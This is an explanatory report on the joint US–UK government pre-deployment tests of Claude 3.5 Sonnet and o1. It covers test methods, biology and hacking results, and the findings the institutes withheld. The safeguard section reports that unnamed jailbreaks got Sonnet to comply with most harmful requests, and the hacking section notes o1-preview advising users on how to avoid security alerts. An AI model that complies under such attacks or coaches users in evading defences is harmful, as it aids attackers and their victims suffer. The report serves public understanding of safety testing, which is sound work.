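# Why joint government tests of frontier AI models left out or withheld sensitive results

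## Who tested AI models jointly, and what does a test involve?

Since 2023, several governments have set up small technical bodies, with names such as "AI Safety Institute", to examine the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, sometimes before the public can use them. These are general-purpose systems, so the same model that drafts a letter may also help a chemist plan an experiment or a hacker find a flaw in a program. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published a technical report on each. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a wider group with ten members, began joint exercises at about the same time.

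In the Network's joint tests, governments mostly avoided sensitive subjects. The US–UK tests covered biology and computer hacking, but the institutes published only part of the work.

### The US and UK institutes

The British and American governments announced their institutes in November 2023. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards.

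On 1 April 2024 the two governments agreed a memorandum on joint work. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) lists its main points, which are statements of intent. The institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, explore staff exchanges, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information across their activities, but only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Under that condition, a secrecy law or a contract with a developer could keep one institute's results from the other.

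Tests of unreleased models went beyond that minimum and required the companies' consent. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced on 29 August 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) pointed out the next day that the agreements have no legal force. The British institute's access also rests on voluntary agreements.

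Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one, and neither judged whether a model should be released. In their joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned readers not to take them as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release.

Access that depends on goodwill can also lapse. In September 2026, the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities had deemed them secure, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit. In October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the British institute was testing the latest models again. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, ministers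 never confirmed that the institute had lost all access, but Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Both institutes have changed their names, which makes their documents confusing to compare. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note it later added to its post on the Sonnet test (UK AISI, 2024). Its initials stayed the same. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* describes a body that would still work through voluntary agreements and would focus on national-security risks and assessing foreign AI systems.

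By October 2026 the US body had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. In November it had no permanent leader, and its allocation of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Associated Press also found that the center had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November the agency used NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to request public comment on a draft document, but the draft offers guidance on method, not test results.

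Testing has remained voluntary through all the name changes. In August 2026, the White House finished a framework for testing advanced models, which companies join by choice. CAISI has a role in it, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had disclosed neither the framework document nor the testing metrics.

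### The International Network

The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, one day after the US and UK institutes published their Sonnet report. Its ten members are the United States, which was the first chair, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. They agreed to work together on safety research, good testing practice, common ways to interpret test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. By then, technical staff from the US, the UK and Singapore had led a first joint exercise on a model that Meta had made public.

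The group changed its name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same members and the United Kingdom as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* presents the change as a move towards rigorous and comparable evaluation methods.

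| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The UK and US governments announce their AI safety institutes |
| 1 April 2024 | The two governments agree their memorandum |
| 29 August 2024 | The US institute announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 19 November 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI publish their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 20 November 2024 | The International Network launches in San Francisco |
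| December 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI complete their joint report on o1 |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI |
| December 2025 | The Network takes its present name |
| By October 2026 | The US institute becomes CAISSI |

### How a test runs

In the joint US–UK tests, each institute tested the same model separately, then the two compared methods and findings and published the results in one volume. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic gave both institutes access for a limited period before release. Staff first tried their tests on a small "development set" of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that might hold the model back, such as a confusing instruction or a broken software environment. They fixed what they found, ran the full set, reviewed the results and wrote them up. They found some bugs in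 the test tasks only at that last stage.

The testers ran the full set of o1 tests twice, according to the report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). OpenAI had supplied an early version that had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adapted their own programs to help it recover from errors. Problems remained after the first full run, so staff went back to the development set, made further fixes and ran everything again. The institutes added that a version better tuned for tool use might have scored higher on many of the tests.

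Testers make these repairs to find out what a model can do for someone who has learned to use it well, though the work can look like coaching. A failure caused by a badly worded prompt reveals very little about that. The repairs do involve judgement, and NIST reported from the Network's first exercise that decisions made on the development set can significantly change the final results. Both institutes also spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected real users to discover tricks that a few weeks of testing had missed. Their scores may therefore understate what the models could do.

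The developer receives test results before the public does. Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the upgraded Sonnet came out on 22 October 2024, and the public report followed four weeks later. The private side of the exchange has since grown. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, from May 2025, the British institute repeatedly attacked the company's protections against biological misuse, while OpenAI's engineers strengthened them between rounds. The two teams met roughly every week. The institute had access to unreleased prototypes and to versions of the models with certain guardrails removed. It produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which the public learned of from a summary that OpenAI posted in September.

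Testers have four main techniques, which NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists.

- **Question answering.** The model answers a set of questions, and usually a second model grades the answers against a key, with a human checking.
- **Agent tasks.** The model has to get something done on a computer, step by step, such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.
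- **Expert probing.** A scientist watches the model work and forms a judgement of its strengths and limits.
- **Red teaming.** Specialists play the attacker and look for "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to answer requests that its safeguards should make it refuse.

Agent tasks need the most elaborate setup. The testers' software sends the model a description of the goal, a list of tools (a command line, a file editor and a program for taking other programs apart) and a record of the steps so far. The model replies with its next action. The software carries out that action inside a sealed-off virtual computer, adds the outcome to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model submits a solution or runs out of turns. The limit was 100 messages in the American hacking tests of o1.

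The techniques overlap in practice. US AISI gave the Sonnet model biology software to help it with multiple-choice questions, so a question-answering test became partly an agent task. For o1, hacking specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how hard and realistic the tasks were.

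### What a score means

Many of the scores in the two reports are Pass@N figures, which give the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of N attempts. In a made-up example, a model gets five hacking puzzles and four tries at each. It solves one puzzle every time, another twice, a third once, and the remaining two never. It succeeds in seven of its 20 attempts, so its Pass@1, the average success rate on a single attempt, is 35%. It solves three of the five puzzles at least once, so its Pass@4 is 60%.

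The higher figure, Pass@N, is more informative when a user can easily check whether an attempt succeeded, because the user can discard the failures. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.9^N, or about 65% for ten attempts. Pass@N would not be useful for a multiple-choice question, since someone guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time, without knowing which guess was correct.

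Small differences between scores may be due to chance. The American hacking test had only 40 tasks, so the standard error for a model that solves about 40% of them is nearly eight percentage points. The standard error is roughly how much the score might change if the testers had picked other tasks of the same kind.

The testers also ran the same tasks on models that were already released. If a new model does no better than these reference models, its release probably adds little to what a criminal can already get. For the Sonnet report, the institutes tuned their agent software mainly for Anthropic's models, because they would rather overstate the new model's lead on potentially harmful tasks than miss it.

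### Subject, material and publication

A sensitive domain is a field where details of what a model can do could help someone cause mass harm or damage national security. The main examples are biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyber attack. On the day the Network launched, the US government announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) and gave its own list of sensitive fields. The list included radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Not everything in these fields is dangerous. For example, a test can measure whether a model can read a table in a biology paper, an everyday laboratory skill, without including instructions for making a pathogen.

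For this reason "the institutes avoided sensitive domains" runs together three decisions that an institute makes separately.

Part of designing a test is choosing what to cover. The US–UK teams tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards. The Network's first exercise covered general academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and a model's tendency to make things up when answering from a given text.

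An institute can use a public benchmark, which is a set of questions or tasks that anyone can download, or write private tasks and keep them unpublished. Private tasks stay out of models' training data, so a good score is less likely to reflect memorization. They can also include details that would be unwise to publish. However, outsiders cannot repeat tests that use them.

The last decision is what to share and with whom. A finding may go to the developer, a partner institute, other government agencies or the public. The Network's members still considered this question unsettled after the San Diego meeting. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a tension between being open about methods and not helping anyone reproduce a worrying capability, and adds that the tension is probably weaker for public benchmarks.

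The Sonnet report alone describes three tests of sensitive subjects, which differed in the material used and in whether the results were published. In biology, US AISI used a public benchmark called LAB-Bench and published the model's scores. UK AISI also tested biology but wrote that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". In hacking, UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and published the success rates.

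UK AISI's biology findings are an example of a withheld result, meaning one that an institute obtained but did not publish. Outsiders know about them only because the institute chose to mention them. When a report has no chapter on a particular weapon, readers can't tell from that alone whether the institute withheld its results or never tested the subject.

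## What did the US–UK reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 find?

In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 performed about as well as the best models already public. Both trailed human experts on most biology questions, solved many beginner-level hacking challenges but few harder ones, and did much better on short programming jobs than on long ones. The clearest advance was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model in the test could.

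US AISI and UK AISI compared the upgraded Sonnet with three released models, though not in every test: the June 2024 version of Sonnet (the "older Sonnet") and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For the o1 report, published on 18 December, they added the upgraded Sonnet, which was public by then, to the comparison models. The Sonnet report also covered tests of the model's safeguards, which both institutes got around with known jailbreaks.

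The scores are now out of date. With ten tries at each challenge, o1 solved 45% of a public set of hacking challenges called Cybench, the best result in either report. By 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic ran, without needing repeat tries, according to *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the safety document Anthropic published for Mythos Preview.

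### Biology

US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Models already matched experts on many tests of textbook facts, so small gains on those tests were no longer very informative. LAB-Bench also came with scores from PhD-level biologists, which the institute could compare with the models' scores. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the o1 tests.

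The American tests covered five of the eight LAB-Bench question sets. Both reports show the scores in charts and describe in words the gaps between models and experts.

| Question set | Questions | Task | Upgraded Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | 600 | Interpret and edit DNA and protein sequences | Slightly better, with software tools | Somewhat weaker, with software tools |
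| CloningScenarios | 33 | Work through multi-step jobs that join and copy pieces of DNA | Weaker | Weaker, but equal when the testers took its most common answer out of 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Find and fix faults in laboratory instructions | Weaker | Weaker |
| FigQA | 181 | Read figures in research papers | Weaker | Weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | Read tables in research papers | Similar | Similar |

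US AISI considered the first three sets the most relevant to misuse because they involve the core skills of working with biological agents. Those three don't include TableQA, the only set where both models kept up with experts without any help.

The biologists had used software for SeqQA and CloningScenarios, so the institute gave the models similar tools in a Python environment, with packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers, the short strands that mark where DNA copying begins. Staff ran trials, read the logs and adjusted the setup wherever a model kept making the same mistake. With these tools, the upgraded Sonnet overtook the experts on SeqQA, and o1 improved to just below their level. The tools made little difference to either model on CloningScenarios.

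o1 reached the experts' level on CloningScenarios only when the institute ran each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. Unlike Pass@N, this method doesn't require anyone to know which answer is right, so an ordinary user could copy it. US AISI did not try it on SeqQA, because running 600 questions 20 times each would have cost too much. The result for CloningScenarios also rests on only 33 questions, each worth three percentage points.

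The human scores are estimates too. The biologists could skip questions, but US AISI made the models answer all of them. To make the scores comparable, it credited the biologists with the score of a random guess on each question they skipped. For example, if every question had four options, a biologist who answered 60 out of 100 questions and got 50 right would receive another ten points for the 40 skipped questions, for a score of 60%. An expert could often rule out one or two options and do better than a random guess, so the method probably underestimates the biologists' scores a little.

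The institute also repeated the test under LAB-Bench's original rules, with no tools and the option not to answer. The models attempted fewer questions than the experts and still got a larger share of those wrong, although the experts had often used tools that the models lacked.

A model can score on multiple-choice questions by eliminating wrong answers. To check for this, the American testers rewrote 200 SeqQA questions so that o1 had to produce the answer itself, according to US AISI and UK AISI. o1 and most of the other models generally did worse. Part of the drop came from strict grading, since o1 often missed by one. In one case it gave the length of a copied stretch of DNA as 380, when the answer key had 379. The multiple-choice scores therefore probably overstate the models' ability, and the free-response scores understate it.

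Later models did much better than this. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which covers 27 models, found that the best ones beat the experts' reported score on CloningScenarios without tools. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, the successor to LAB-Bench, confirmed that models had passed the human level on that set, but repeated earlier warnings about how the human score was obtained. They also acknowledged that LAB-Bench had used multiple-choice answers to make grading easier and had framed some tasks unrealistically. Every model they tested did worse on the new version, which asks for open answers and often requires the model to find the relevant file or paper first.

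### Hacking: the American tests

Both institutes measured hacking skill with "capture the flag" challenges, a format from security competitions. The organisers hide a secret string of text, the flag, in a computer system, and a player gets it by finding and exploiting a weakness. A program can check the answer instantly, which makes the format convenient for testing AI models.

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) collected 40 of these challenges from four professional-level competitions for *Cybench*. They recorded how long the first human team took to solve each one, a rough measure of difficulty that ranges from two minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. When they tested eight models without hints, none solved a challenge that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

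US AISI got better results on the same challenges. It fixed faults in some of them, used its own agent software, and gave each model ten tries of up to 100 messages. With this setup, o1-preview, which Zhang and colleagues had also tested, solved challenges with first-solve times of 20 and 32 minutes.

The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges within ten tries (a Pass@10 of 32.5%), and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). Sonnet's average success rate on a single try was 26.5%, with a standard error of 6.6 percentage points. The institute concluded that any difference between Sonnet and the best reference models was smaller than the measurement error.

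o1's lead was larger. It solved 18 challenges, or 45%, against 14 for the best reference model. The standard error on each score is about eight points, so the percentages alone would be weak evidence of a difference. But every model faced the same 40 challenges, and o1 solved each one that any reference model had solved, plus three more. All three were cryptography challenges, with first-solve times between 36 and 65 minutes. It solved one of them on all ten tries, another on three and the last on only one, so the advance was real but uneven.

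o1 kept solving new challenges late in its message allowance, after the other models had mostly stalled. For Sonnet, cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 had lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. No model in either report solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team longer than 75 minutes.

### Hacking: the British skill scale

UK AISI took 15 of its 47 challenges from a public competition, and its own staff and outside specialists wrote the private ones. Most challenges came with only a brief instruction, so the model had to find the weakness itself. Expert reviewers rated each challenge from 0 to 6 by how skilled a person would have to be to solve it.

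| Level | Skill | Description | Use in the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No security skills | None |
| 1 | Technical non-expert | Technical background, such as software engineering, but little or no security knowledge | Most challenges |
| 2 | Apprentice | One to three years of professional security work | Second-largest group |
| 3 | Practitioner | Three to ten years | A few |
| 4 | Expert | Veteran with deep knowledge of several areas | Two in the o1 test |
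| 5 | Moderately resourced nation state | Government hacking team | None |
| 6 | Well-resourced nation state | Leading government hacking team | None |

The reviewers rated each challenge separately in up to nine skill areas, so a single challenge could count as beginner-level in network operations and apprentice-level in exploiting a weakness. The institute left three of the nine areas out of the Sonnet test.

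The upgraded Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 challenges at technical non-expert level in at least one of ten tries. The older Sonnet solved 82% and GPT-4o 52%. On the 14 apprentice-level challenges, the scores were 36%, 29% and 0%, respectively. The upgraded Sonnet solved five of these and the older one four. The upgraded model improved more clearly at exploiting weaknesses at the lowest level, where the success rate rose from 59% to 82%.

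Staff also gave Sonnet hints or edited its work when it failed, to see how much human help it needed. On a private challenge rated between practitioner and expert, it consistently found two of the three weaknesses but showed no sign of being able to exploit the hard one, even with further hints. On an apprentice-level web challenge, it could not write a working attack even after the tester supplied the right strategy and part of the code. In a network challenge, it drew up a correct plan but failed to carry it out. These trials involved only three challenges, but they are more informative than a success rate because they show where the model got stuck, which was often in turning a weakness it had recognised into an attack.

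Sonnet did slightly worse on the private challenges than on the public ones, which could mean that it had seen some public solutions in training. UK AISI considered this comparison highly uncertain because the groups were small and contained different kinds of challenge.

o1 did no better than Sonnet on the British tests. It solved 79% of the challenges at technical non-expert level, against Sonnet's 90%, and failed one beginner challenge in all ten tries that both versions of Sonnet had managed once. In most skill areas the two models were within the margin of error of each other. Newer models have since improved on these results, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on apprentice-level tasks at 50% in 2025, up from 9% in late 2023.

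### Software and AI development

The institutes tested programming because a model that cannot hack very well might still help someone build a specialised one that can, and because models that speed up AI research make progress harder to predict.

US AISI used MLAgentBench, in which a model has to improve another AI system, for example by training a program to recognise sea creatures in underwater photographs. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) introduced 13 such tasks, and its best agent succeeded on 37.5% of attempts on average. US AISI dropped four tasks that came with little or no starting code and wrote much fuller instructions for the other nine.

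The tasks measure quality in different units, so the institute converted every result to a common scale:

score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (best human result − starting result)

A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting program, and 100% meant matching the best human entry on a public leaderboard. If the starting program classified 60% of photographs correctly, the best human entry 90% and the agent's version 81%, the agent gained 21 of the 30 percentage points between the first two and scored 70%. For tasks without a leaderboard, 100% meant the highest possible result. An agent that submitted nothing scored zero.

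The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, compared with 46% for the older Sonnet and 23% for GPT-4o. It had the highest average on six of the nine tasks, but the institute found no statistically significant improvement over the older Sonnet. On a task that involved making a language model run faster, the upgraded Sonnet scored 10% and the older Sonnet 47%. In the o1 tests, o1 averaged 48%, almost the same as the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview at 49% each. When the testers kept only the best of ten attempts at each task, o1 rose to 81%, o1-preview to 78% and the upgraded Sonnet to 73%, again with overlapping margins of error.

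UK AISI tested both models on its own collection of tasks, just over half of which it adapted from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. Some, such as looking something up in saved web pages, would take a human expert five minutes. Others, such as writing a fast program to remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences, would take hours. Sonnet succeeded on 66% of attempts at the software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the older Sonnet, and on 47% of the general reasoning tasks, compared with 35% for GPT-4o.

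o1 scored 57% on general reasoning, about the same as o1-preview, but only 50% on software engineering, where Sonnet scored 67%. About seven points of that 17-point gap come from one family of tasks, in which the model has to notice that a tool it is using may be faulty. o1 succeeded on 24% of these attempts, while o1-preview and Sonnet both managed more than 70%. Given the early version's trouble with tools, its low score may reflect an unfinished product more than weak programming.

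Both models did very badly at machine-learning jobs that take a human expert an hour or more. Sonnet scored 5% in the first report, succeeding in two of 20 attempts to debug a faulty training run and none of ten attempts to remove duplicates. Staff who read its attempts to remove duplicates found that it tried more varied solutions than the other models but never tested its program on a small part of the data first.

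### How much the scores moved between the two reports

The US and UK testers ran many of the same tests on the upgraded Sonnet twice, first for its own report and a month later to compare it with o1. Comparing the two sets of scores gives a rough check on how much results can vary when the model stays nearly the same.

| Test | Sonnet, November | Sonnet, December | o1, December |
|---|---|---|---|
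| Cybench, Pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% |
| UK hacking, technical non-expert, Pass@10 | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| UK hacking, apprentice, Pass@10 | 36% of 14 challenges | 46% of 13 challenges | 36% or 46% |
| MLAgentBench, average | 57% | 49% | 48% |
| UK software engineering, single attempt | 66% | 67% | 50% |

Sonnet's score on apprentice-level Cybench challenges rose by ten percentage points, from five successes out of 14 to six out of 13, because it solved one more challenge and the total fell by one.

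Scores on MLAgentBench fell instead, and the older Sonnet's dropped even further, from 46% to 30%. For the o1 report, US AISI had raised the message limit from 60 to 100, capped tool running time at two hours, and doubled the attempts at each task from five to ten. The December results also cover only eight tasks, although the text refers to nine. That omission can't explain the newer Sonnet's decline, because leaving the same task out of the November results would have raised its average slightly, to 58%. The November tests had also used a pre-release version of the newer Sonnet, while the December tests used the public one.

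The o1 report has two scores for o1 at apprentice level. In its summary, o1 ties with Sonnet at 46%, but in its main text o1 has 36%, ten points behind Sonnet. The lower figure is probably right, since the accompanying blog post, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also has 36%. But 36% doesn't fit a total of 13 challenges, where four successes would be 31% and five would be 38%. It would fit five out of 14, the number of apprentice-level challenges in November, so the testers may have mixed up two versions of the list. The Sonnet report is also inconsistent about the best reference score on MLAgentBench, which is 48% in the summary and 46% in the detailed results.

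This makes small gaps between the models meaningless, but it doesn't undermine the broad finding that they were close to each other and to what was already public. The institutes noted in December that their margins of error don't include the effect of redesigning the agent software. Sonnet's eight-point fall on MLAgentBench is larger than most of the gaps between the leading models in either report.

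### What the institutes said the results could not show

The institutes warned in both reports that their scores "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" between models. Agent software can suit one model better than another, and the testers mostly gave each model the same number of tries, whatever it cost to run. A user with a fixed budget might get more from a cheaper model by running it many more times.

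The institutes also said that the scores were not enough to determine how likely or serious any harm would be, since that depends on much besides the model. Their claims about o1 covered only the early version they had tested, which lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. UK AISI had tried only one agent design and said that it could not judge the upper limit of o1's hacking ability in the time available.

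The comparisons with people rely on competition times, which measure human skill only roughly because team sizes varied between competitions. The challenges also have no one defending the system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* has since argued that hacking tests need active defenders, partly because models may soon solve nearly all of the existing challenges.

US AISI remained uncertain how o1's biology scores might translate into real-world risk. It wanted "uplift" studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people carry out practical laboratory tasks, but had no results from such studies at the time of the o1 report.

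## What did the two US–UK reports leave out?

The institutes never tested some subjects, including knowledge of biological weapons. They also ran some tests and collected some expert opinions without publishing the findings. For other tests, they published the scores but withheld the tasks or the methods of attack. They disclosed most of these gaps, often in the passages on future work at the end of each chapter. Readers can find a few only by comparing the described methods with the results.

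### Subjects that the institutes did not test

US AISI's biology tests of Sonnet covered only practical laboratory research tasks. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledged at the end of the biology chapter that the tests did not cover the model's knowledge of biological weapons or its ability to help with other plainly dangerous activities. US AISI used the same question sets for o1, so the same limit applies, but the December report on o1 doesn't include the warning. Someone who read only that report could think US AISI had tested weapons knowledge directly.

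US AISI ran three of LAB-Bench's eight question sets only in a side test, which used the benchmark's original rules and no software tools. In one of those sets, the models declined to answer a very large number of questions because the answers depended on material the models didn't have.

Neither report has a chapter on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Sonnet safeguard tests included requests about chemical weapons, but they measured whether the model would refuse, not how capable it was. All three fields are on the US taskforce's list of sensitive subjects, so the government considered them important. It is unclear from the reports whether either institute privately tested models' capabilities in these fields.

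UK AISI left three skill areas out of its hacking tests: social engineering (tricking people into giving access), malicious code, and knowledge of critical national infrastructure. The exclusion of malicious code isn't clear-cut, because the institute also counted two tasks in the o1 test that involved some of it. None of its challenges reached the two nation-state levels at the top of its skill scale.

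The lack of nation-state challenges probably matters less than the lack of social engineering tests. Both models failed more than half of the apprentice-level challenges, so they would probably have failed all the nation-state ones. But those failures are weak evidence about social engineering, because a model that can't finish an attack on a server may still write a convincing phishing email. UK AISI considered automated challenges a poor way to measure this skill and wanted to study how people use a model for it.

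US AISI's longer list of missing hacking skills included writing attacks for publicly known flaws, gathering information about a target, adapting malware, and moving through a network unnoticed after breaking in. The institutes also suggested giving the model to an expert operator. British staff had tried a small version of this with Sonnet by giving it hints on three challenges. The institutes' blog post on o1 also lists expert probing among their techniques, but the technical report has no results from such trials with o1. The blog post may refer to unpublished work.

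The chapter titles don't fully reflect what the institutes covered. UK AISI's software engineering tasks included building a fake version of Anthropic's programming interface that steals users' access keys, which is closer to malicious code than to ordinary programming. o1 succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The o1 report also has no chapter on safeguards, and the institutes did not explain why. The version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for release, so testing its refusals would have revealed little about the public product.

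### The unpublished British biology findings

The biology chapters of both reports begin by saying that US AISI and UK AISI assessed the model's ability to help with practical biological research. They then say that UK AISI is not publishing its findings "at this time". That sentence is identical in the November and December reports, and neither gives a reason. In their blog posts, the institutes said that the biology findings came only from American testing.

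Readers can't tell which tasks UK AISI used, whether the tasks touched on weapons, how human experts did on them, or whether the results were reassuring. The words "at this time" allow for later publication.

Biology is the only subject both institutes tested where readers have to rely on one institute's results. Both published results for hacking, software and, in Sonnet's case, safeguards. A second set of biology results would have been especially useful because the institutes' findings can differ. In hacking, o1 led on the American challenges but not on the British ones, so a reader with only one set of scores would have formed a different opinion of the model.

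UK AISI had been more open in May 2024, when it shared a snapshot of methods and results from tests of leading models, covering chemical and biological abilities as well as hacking. In November, it released nothing about Sonnet's biological abilities. In *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), a summary published the same day as the results, the regulatory news service MLex noted that only the American biology results were available.

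*Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, a later profile in Raconteur, reports that the institute had tested 22 models, which it did not name, but had published only two detailed evaluations. Those two are probably the Sonnet and o1 reports. If so, neither of the institute's detailed public evaluations includes its biology results.

Readers could not get the missing material from OpenAI either. Both developers had received the institutes' initial findings before release, but neither joint report specifies whether these included the British biology results. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint tests. In its safety document on o1, OpenAI wrote that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report".

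### The missing expert opinions

The o1 tests produced another set of findings that the public hasn't seen. The hacking specialists who read transcripts of the models' attempts included people from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They judged the difficulty and realism of the Cybench challenges and, according to US AISI and UK AISI, also gave opinions on what the models' strengths and limitations might mean for real attacks.

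None of those opinions appear in the report. The results chapter has average success rates, a table of all 40 challenges, and an analysis of how many messages the models needed. The passage on future work doesn't attribute anything to the specialists, and the blog post mentions only that the two agencies helped.

o1 stood out from the other models by solving three more cryptography challenges, but the scores don't show whether that matters outside a competition. The specialists' opinions might have settled this, since they had read the transcripts with roughly that question in mind. Their views may have influenced the institute's cautious wording or its list of further tests, but the public can't check. The report has no sentence like the one about British biology to tell readers that something is missing.

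The role of the government biology specialists who helped with the o1 tests is even less clear. US AISI and UK AISI credited them in the blog post, but the technical report doesn't mention them. The blog post doesn't specify whether they helped to choose the questions, checked the answers or judged the risks.

### Scores without the tasks behind them

UK AISI designed its 32 private hacking challenges partly to represent particular kinds of misuse, but it didn't name those kinds. The reports contain one-line descriptions of six sample challenges, the names of several others, and success rates grouped by skill and difficulty. US AISI gave much more detail for Cybench, including the name of every challenge and each model's success rate on it. Anyone can download the Cybench challenges and repeat the test.

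The private challenges also make the British skill scale hard to check. The people who wrote or adapted a challenge proposed its difficulty rating, and one of the institute's researchers then adjusted the ratings for consistency. For the 15 public challenges, reviewers could also look at how human competitors had done. For the other 32, outsiders have to trust the institute's judgement that a challenge is at "apprentice" level rather than slightly above or below it.

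The o1 report gives almost no method for one of its findings. In "additional testing" by UK AISI, o1-preview warned users when a technique it recommended might set off security alerts and advised them on how to avoid this. The institute thought that o1 could probably do the same. UK AISI didn't describe the prompts or report how many times it had tried. US AISI listed evading a target's defences among the skills that might need new kinds of test, and this brief remark is the closest the o1 report comes to covering it.

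### The safeguard tests

For the Sonnet safeguard tests, US AISI and UK AISI published the attacks' success rates but did not identify the attacks, so the report does not show readers how to defeat the safeguards. Each institute numbered its attacks separately and indicated broadly whether each one came from public sources or its own staff.

US AISI took its harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and they covered hacking, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities. A second model graded Sonnet's replies for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. When the testers made the requests directly, 98% of the replies got the lowest score. With each of the four attacks, at least half of the replies scored 4 or 5.

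UK AISI also used HarmBench, harmful agent tasks, and 46 of the 115 criminal requests on a private list it had prepared with advice from the Home Office, the British interior ministry. When UK AISI used its main attack, Sonnet complied with 78% of the HarmBench requests on the first try and with 98% in at least one of five tries.

Attacks of this kind can make a model less capable, and so make its harmful answers less useful. To check for this, staff applied the attack to difficult but harmless science questions. Sonnet's accuracy fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person.

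US AISI was unusually open about the grading. It printed the grader's full instructions and compared the grader's scores with staff scores for 50 replies. The scores matched exactly on 32 and differed by at most one point on 47. But staff had scored by intuition, without written criteria. And outsiders couldn't reproduce even the grading exactly, because the grader was a version of Sonnet that Anthropic hadn't released and that doesn't refuse harmful material.

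The success rates are better evidence of whether a model refuses than of how dangerous its answers are. On ordinary questions, UK AISI counted a reply as a success for the attacker if it was relevant and helpful, without checking whether the information was correct. The American grader did consider accuracy, but it was itself a model and had no answer key. So a reply could score well and still contain a mistake that would ruin an attempt to use it.

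The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, found the Sonnet results alarming. It said the model could outperform human experts at working with DNA and protein sequences, and that public jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. "Dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms are a terrible combination," it wrote. It argued that such results would lead to a recall in any other industry, and it wanted Congress to formally authorise the American institute.

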